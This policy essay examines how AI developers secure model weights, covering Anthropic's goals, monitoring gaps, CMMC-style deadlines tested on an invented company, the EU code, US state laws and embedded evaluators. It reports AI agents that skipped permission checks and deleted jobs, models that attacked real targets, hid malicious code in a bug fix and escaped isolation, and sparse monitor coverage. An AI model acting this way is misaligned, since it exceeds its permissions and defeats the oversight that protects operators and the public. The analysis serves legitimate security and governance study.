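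The jailbreak goal had the best test of completion. Anthropic judged its own work, but it had said publicly in advance that its automated system must do at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward program. It compared the two on eight questions and three generations of filters, or 24 combinations. The system matched the best human attempt in one combination and beat it in the other 23.

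### The security goals still open

The largest open goal is less precise. Anthropic (2026) aims to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of key security improvements by July 1, 2027. In October it added the security of its computing platforms and the physical security of data centers to the list because it was building more of its own infrastructure.

Finishing a strong majority of the items may not remove most of the risk. If the list had 40 items, the company could finish 32 and leave the eight that matter most. CMMC prevents this by limiting which requirements can wait. Anthropic shows the unredacted roadmap to its employees and board, some of whom could check which items remain.

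A second goal, due January 1, 2027, is to keep central records of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for threats, including insiders who might steal a model. According to the August risk report, the company's automated monitors covered all the traffic from some common internal tools, but only 0.2 percent of certain other traffic in which models used tools. If the company sampled that traffic at random, an agent that made 100 such requests would have about an 18 percent chance of having at least one checked.

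The report also describes an agent that went entirely unmonitored. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave it an open-ended task on a very sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes this agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. As of August, its monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

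### A promise dropped before it came due

In 2023 Anthropic also promised to define the next level, ASL-4, before it trained models that needed ASL-3. The definition was to include "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was approaching the ASL-4 threshold. The promise mattered for weight security because a developer that has not decided what would trigger an upgrade can easily start it too late.

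Anthropic withdrew the promise on March 31, 2025, less than two months before it released Opus 4. It wrote in the changelog that dangerous capabilities do not fall into neat levels, and that defining each level in advance would add needless complexity. By May the policy contained general thresholds for ASL-4, and the company had determined that Opus 4 did not require that level. But the policy lacked the detailed warning tests, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. An Anthropic spokesperson rejected the suggestion that the company could change its policy at any time, pointing out that the board must approve changes.

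That procedure makes a sudden reversal harder, but the company can still drop a promise before anyone can say it was broken. In a smaller example from October 2024, Anthropic reported finishing a round of capability tests three days after its three-month limit. It said the extra days had improved the tests, and it extended the limit to six months.

The goal that Anthropic retired in October 2026 ended differently because its date had already passed. The company acknowledged that it had tested its safety arguments less extensively than it had intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data because those checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. That is a sensible reason to stop, and stating it openly let readers distinguish the part Anthropic had deliberately dropped from the part it had not completed.

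### Holding back a model instead

A developer whose protections aren't ready can also delay a release. In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic had no plans to release one of its own stronger models, and had kept Claude Mythos 5 from general release until it had better safeguards against misuse for hacking.

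Delaying the release of a dangerous model keeps it away from ordinary users, whose access is the main concern with misuse. Delay does less against theft, because someone can steal the weights as soon as the company has trained the model. Anthropic acknowledges that theft becomes more attractive as it closes the legitimate ways to use or imitate its models. The company therefore needs to secure the weights by the time training produces a dangerous model, even if the company never sells access.

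Stronger models may also help attackers. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models that had internet access and reduced safeguards. In ten runs the models took unauthorized action against real targets. In the most serious case, an agent tried to hide malicious code in a genuine bug fix for a public software project. In 2025 Anthropic considered six routes to the weights, including attacks through outside software. ASL-3 covers criminal groups and excludes the most capable states, but that distinction becomes less useful if models give criminals some of a state's skills.

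### What outsiders have been able to check

A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI use, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic had fixed some of them by August. The test covered only one part of the company's security and did not produce an overall grade.

RAND's levels would be a natural grading scale, but the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, could only estimate where companies stood because the information wasn't public. A former member of Anthropic's security team made a more general judgment in a talk titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. These are informed opinions from people in the field, not results from the tests of individual controls that a FedRAMP or CMMC assessor would carry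 out.

The new policy provides for more outside review. About once a year, Anthropic must hire a third party to assess whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its security works. A fuller external review of a risk report, in which reviewers would see nearly everything, is mandatory only if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and omits information readers would need to judge the risk.

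Anthropic publicly acknowledges that it cannot stop sophisticated insiders or states using new kinds of attack, and it believes that no other leading developer can either. Its ASL-3 security standard has excluded such attackers from its scope since May 2025, so this weakness does not break a promise.

The August report lists ten controls on the weights, including approval by two people and limits on outgoing data. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the controls, but it redacted the caveats and didn't identify the six. A caveat could mean that a control has a trivial exception, or that it leaves an entire data center uncovered. Anthropic has a good reason for secrecy, since a precise list would help a thief decide where to start. But it could publish the number of open exceptions and how long they have been open without revealing where they are.

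Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been skeptical of such reports but changed his mind. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad as those Anthropic described, and he did not expect the company to disclose them all. His favorable view assumes that Anthropic did not leave out the worst ones.

The report includes one case of unauthorized access. In April 2026, contractors at outside data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took model weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors lost access when Anthropic cut them off, whereas a thief with the weights could have kept using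 the models indefinitely.

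## Whether capped, dated credit would work for AI developers

Nobody has yet applied CMMC-style caps to an AI developer's protection of its model weights, so this section uses an invented case to compare such caps with other approaches that government programs have tried. No regulator has ruled on such a case, so the verdicts are inferences from those programs' rules.

### One developer under four rules

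Northfield AI, an invented company, has trained a model that could help criminals break into hospital computers. The company says its security meets RAND's SL3, the level meant to stop cybercrime groups and insiders. An outside assessor checks a list of safeguards worth 100 points in total and finds five safeguards missing. All five appear in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, but the points and repair times are invented.

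| Missing safeguard | Points lost | Months to fix |
|---|---:|---:|
| Limits on how fast data can leave through software with access to the weights | 5 | 4 |
| A register of every device and place that stores the weights | 1 | 1 |
| A check every six months of who can reach the weights | 1 | 1 |
| Integrity tests for staff | 1 | 3 |
| Hardware that shields the weights while the model runs | 1 | 24 |

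The assessor calls the missing data limits critical because an intruder could copy the weights before anyone noticed. Northfield loses only one point over the special hardware, since few people can reach the machines and the company encrypts the weights in storage. Its score is 91. Suppose Northfield may run the model only while it has permission, and must otherwise keep the weights offline, where they are much harder to steal.

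| Rule | At the assessment | After 4 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans without a cap | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| CMMC-style caps | Fail, because of the critical gap | Conditional pass | Fail, because the 180 days have run out |
| No credit | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Published list of accepted weaknesses | May run; five gaps disclosed | May run; one gap disclosed | May run; hardware gap marked as accepted |

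The table assumes that Northfield does all the work on schedule. Under uncapped plans, which the Defense Department accepted in 2017, the company would still have passed at 12 months even if it had done nothing. It could have run the model from the first day without the safeguard most likely to stop a theft.

CMMC-style caps would make Northfield fix the critical gap before running the model, despite its high score. But they would work badly for the hardware, because the conditional pass would expire around month 10, long before anyone could finish a two-year project. Northfield could ask for a new assessment and another 180 days, which CMMC's section on plans does not forbid, but it would be renewing a deadline it could never have met.

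With no credit, a gap that its assessor considers minor would keep Northfield from running the model for two years. A published list, modeled on FedRAMP's accepted vulnerabilities, would cause no delay and would give the public the most information. But somebody would still have to read the list and be able to act on it.

These results depend heavily on how many points the assessor takes off. If the assessor had taken off three points for the hardware, Northfield could not have received even a conditional pass, and under the caps it would have waited the same two years as under the rule without credit.

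### Reasons to give credit for unfinished work

A pass-or-fail grade does not show progress. After four months, Northfield has closed four of its five gaps, including the critical one, but under the no-credit rule it has the same failing grade as on the first day. A company with 30 gaps would get that grade too. The rule also gives Northfield no incentive to fix the critical gap early, since it cannot pass until the hardware is ready.

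A strict rule that makes a company shut down a valuable model after reporting a gap can also give managers a reason to test less or to decide that the missing safeguard was never required. They would also have a strong incentive to narrow the standard shortly before a release, as Anthropic did in May 2025, though nobody has shown that it did so to avoid failing.

The measures for RAND's highest security levels could take about five years, so a no-credit rule at those levels would amount to a long ban on any model that needed those measures. A ban may be the right policy for a sufficiently dangerous model, but a government that wants one should adopt it openly rather than as a side effect of how an assessor grades unfinished work.

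Another way to recognize partial progress is to start with a less demanding audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes this for the near term, with an assurance level called AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and the more demanding AAL-2 for the leading part of the field. An assurance level describes how much confidence an audit provides, so the proposal phases in stricter audits but doesn't specify how much security work a developer may postpone. The drawback is that a lighter audit is less likely to find a gap that the developer has missed or hidden. The paper acknowledges that auditing also benefits from whistleblower protection, clear liability and disclosure rules that make companies state claims worth checking.

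### What a later repair cannot undo

The main objection to credit is that repairs reduce risk only after they are made. If Northfield's missing data limits create a 1 percent chance of theft each month, independently of the other months, the chance of at least one theft over *n* months is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Months the gap stays open | Chance of theft |
|---:|---:|
| 4 | 3.9% |
| 6 | 5.9% |
| 12 | 11.4% |
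| 24 | 21.4% |

A perfect repair at the end of month 24 would remove the risk from month 25 onward, but there would still be a 21 percent chance that someone had already taken the weights.

The 1 percent figure is only an illustration. If the true monthly risk were 0.1 percent, the chance of a loss over two years would be about 2.4 percent, and a long repair schedule would be much easier to defend. The risk also adds up across companies. If five developers each had a gap that carried a 1 percent monthly risk for six months, the chance that at least one of them lost its weights would be about 26 percent.

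The same arithmetic supports temporary protection. Suppose Northfield cannot finish the permanent repair for two years, but after one month it moves the weights to a few closely watched machines, which cuts the monthly risk by 90 percent. Its total risk over the two years would be about 3.3 percent. A company that did nothing for six months and then fixed the problem completely would face a total risk of 5.9 percent. A rule based only on completion dates would favor the second company, even though it took the greater risk.

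The theft of model weights cannot be undone, as was true of the theft of background investigation files from OPM. Unlike the files, the weights are a working tool, which the thief can use repeatedly or give to others.

Their danger can fade as freely available models catch up. The EU code exempts a model from its security commitment once it is less capable than a model anyone can download. For any one model, Northfield's gap might therefore matter for less than two years. But if the company trained a stronger model on the same systems, the gap would expose that model too.

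### How AI developers differ from agencies and contractors

A senior official must accept a federal system's remaining risk, though that official sometimes signs without reading the documents. An AI developer usually decides for itself whether to accept the risk. Its executives benefit from running the model, while much of the harm from the model's theft could fall on people who never dealt with the company. Federal officials also have a conflict, since their agencies depend on the systems they approve, but the officials do not earn revenue from those systems.

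Under CMMC, the Defense Department can also withhold a contract. An AI developer may have millions of customers, and losing one would rarely change its plans. A ban on sales would still leave the weights exposed to theft, so an effective penalty would have to limit further training or the company's own use of the model.

CMMC's caps rely on 110 requirements with fixed point values. The EU code has the beginnings of such a list, with measures against outside attackers, insiders and models that try to copy themselves. But it does not rank these measures, and a company may substitute others that achieve the same objectives. An assessor therefore could not use the code to decide which gaps Northfield had to close first, though the flexibility makes sense in a field whose technology changes quickly.

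AI development also moves too fast for a 180-day deadline. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists reviews of GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025, o3 and o4-mini on April 16, and GPT-5 on August 7. The first and last of these dates are 161 days apart. If OpenAI had received a conditional status with GPT-4.5, it would have released two more rounds of models before that status expired.

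### Deadlines based on capability

Whoever sets a fixed date assumes that the danger will stay about the same until then. If Northfield trained a stronger model after three months and its monthly theft risk doubled to 2 percent, the chance of theft over six months would rise from about 6 to about 9 percent. Theft of the stronger model would probably also do more harm.

The model can also be part of the threat. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal tests in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got past controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A safeguard that is adequate for one model may therefore fail with a more capable one.

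The same paper proposes that governments require developers to secure their systems, and that rules become stricter as capabilities grow. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a more specific checkpoint. A developer would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

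This approach would tie the work to the point when the danger might increase. However, OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, and a document can contain promises just as a plan can. If Northfield could satisfy the checkpoint by describing its future data limits, it would again get credit for work it had not done.

Capability triggers can also come too late for safeguards that take years to build. The EU code partly deals with this by having companies estimate when they will exceed the highest risk tier that their models have reached. If Northfield expected to exceed that tier in 12 months, it would know that its 24-month hardware project would finish too late. It could then delay the model or find a substitute safeguard.

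Calendar dates would still be useful for the repairs themselves, because a capability trigger alone would let Northfield leave its easy repairs undone for years if models improved more slowly than expected. A combined rule could require each repair by a fixed date or before the next risk tier, whichever came first. Northfield's current model already needs the data limits, so neither kind of extension would be justified for them.

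### Staged security in the EU code

The EU code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the part of the AI Act that covers the most advanced models. The code's drafters assumed that part would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

The code allows companies to stage their security work "in line with the increase in model capabilities". But it also requires them to determine that a model's risks are acceptable before they proceed with it. If they can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, they must act before proceeding. Read together, these provisions allow a company to postpone a safeguard that its current model does not yet need, but not to run a model with unacceptable risks because it has promised to fix them later.

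Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and names the attackers its security should stop. Northfield could decide that its existing access controls make up for the missing data limits. The code requires Northfield to justify that decision to the EU's AI Office, but it has no list of gaps that can't be postponed and no time limit for repairs.

Companies also send the AI Office a report on each model. It must describe the security measures in place and how they meet the company's goal, with RAND's report on securing weights as one possible reference. The company also gives a high-level description of any new safeguards it intends to add for future versions of the model over the next six months. Unlike in a plan of action, the company does not have to connect each safeguard with a known gap, name an owner or set a completion date. The description is also "subject to change" under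 the code.

A few of its provisions do grant credit with a time limit. A company acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report immediately. The interim report must justify the decision to proceed but can omit the detailed description of security measures. The AI Office might therefore receive that description three weeks after the model went on sale.

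Another provision covers models that companies have evaluated less thoroughly because they resemble an older, safe one. If the older model loses its safe status, the company has six months to find another suitable comparison or complete the work it skipped. This is similar to CMMC's conditional status, but it applies to risk assessment rather than protecting weights.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission could begin enforcing the rules for advanced models on August 2, 2026, by requesting information, gaining access to models or recalling them. Models released before August 2, 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, which was released in May 2025, have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

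The Commission will also need people who can judge security claims. The code's chairs urged it to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. The code calls for an independent security review mainly where a company's own expertise is inadequate, so a large developer with a capable security team could argue that it does not need one.

### State laws in the US

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorized changes or transfers (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Developers must update it at least once a year. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

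Requiring companies to describe their security does not require them to meet a particular level of it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law lacks standards and a way to update them. The group wants a federal law that would let agencies set and enforce minimum safety measures. Caps would need such standards, because an official cannot limit the number of unmet requirements before deciding what the requirements are.

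SB 53 may even discourage dated promises. Northfield would take less legal risk if it described only the safeguards it already had than if it promised the data limits within four months. Contractors face a similar problem with the completion dates they post, although they are required to post them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that developers can also redact their frameworks to protect cybersecurity. Redacting the details of a weakness is sensible, but the exception could also keep readers from knowing whether a weakness exists.

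New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Americans for Responsible Innovation had cited an earlier version as a better model because it required companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections and to avoid releasing models with unreasonable catastrophic risks. Amendments signed in March 2026 brought the act into line with California's law, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks required by the two laws as identical.

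New York does have a regulator that could do more, the Department of Financial Services, which has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the department received broad powers to write and enforce rules. The department could conceivably ask developers how many security exceptions they have and how long each has been open, but nobody has tested how far its new powers extend. Davis Polk notes that the act also sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. A fast report would help others respond to a theft but wouldn't prevent it.

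Illinois went further on verification in July 2026, when it became the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement begins on January 1, 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Auditors will check whether a company complies with the law's requirements for its framework. These audits could catch a developer that falsely claims to have data limits, but they would not necessarily show whether those limits would stop a thief.

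### What embedded assessors can check

Outside assessors working inside AI companies could provide some of the missing verification before 2028. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September that embedded evaluators would verify whether the company followed its "safety practices and commitments". That pledge is broad enough for a METR team to examine weight security, which is one of those commitments.

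METR's first report after the announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. A report on weight security would probably need redactions too.

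OpenAI chose Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for its program, which it announced on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* gives the scope as model alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), safeguards and monitoring systems. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert human control. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, and METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and for weaknesses in its monitoring.

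Some of this work is relevant to theft, because a model that evades its monitors might copy its own weights, and the EU code counts such copying as an insider threat. But the announced scope does not include protection against outside hackers and dishonest employees, so a developer could do well in all four assessments and still lack data limits on the systems that hold its weights.

The terms are also restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI decides whether to grant more. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. If a later security assessment had the same publication restriction, the public might learn the least about internal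 models, even if those were the ones thieves most wanted.

Researchers told NPR that the program fell far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it did not meet chief executive Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access, but he welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to.

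### A proposal close to a plan of action

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes something close to a plan of action with outside checks. Evaluators would work continuously inside the company and publish a detailed report at least every quarter, including any recommendations the company had not addressed. The company would name a senior employee to oversee its response, publish a plan for the recommendations it accepted and report its progress. The evaluators could then test whether the repairs worked.

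At Northfield, an outsider would see the data limits in operation before anyone counted that gap as closed. Quarterly reports would also show that the hardware project was on schedule, which a pass-or-fail grade would not. But the company would choose which recommendations to adopt. Charnock and colleagues also prioritize the company's internal use of AI and leave protecting model weights for a later extension.

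The proposal relies mainly on publicity and pressure from the board. Charnock and colleagues would refer serious unresolved problems to a government body once other measures had failed. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that voluntary arrangements are too weak because METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection is persuasive about enforcement, since METR cannot order Anthropic to stop training a model, but less so about information, because METR can publish findings that the company would not have volunteered.

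Publication could serve as a deadline. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that principles OpenAI published in September would give companies time to fix a problem before an assessor made it public. The EU code limits a similar delay. If outside evaluators follow a company's disclosure procedure, the company can hold back their findings for no more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

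Northfield could not install its data limits in 30 business days, but the evaluator could publish only the number of critical gaps still open and the age of the oldest. Northfield would then have a reason to take the weights offline or add temporary protection within weeks, even though the permanent repair would take four months.
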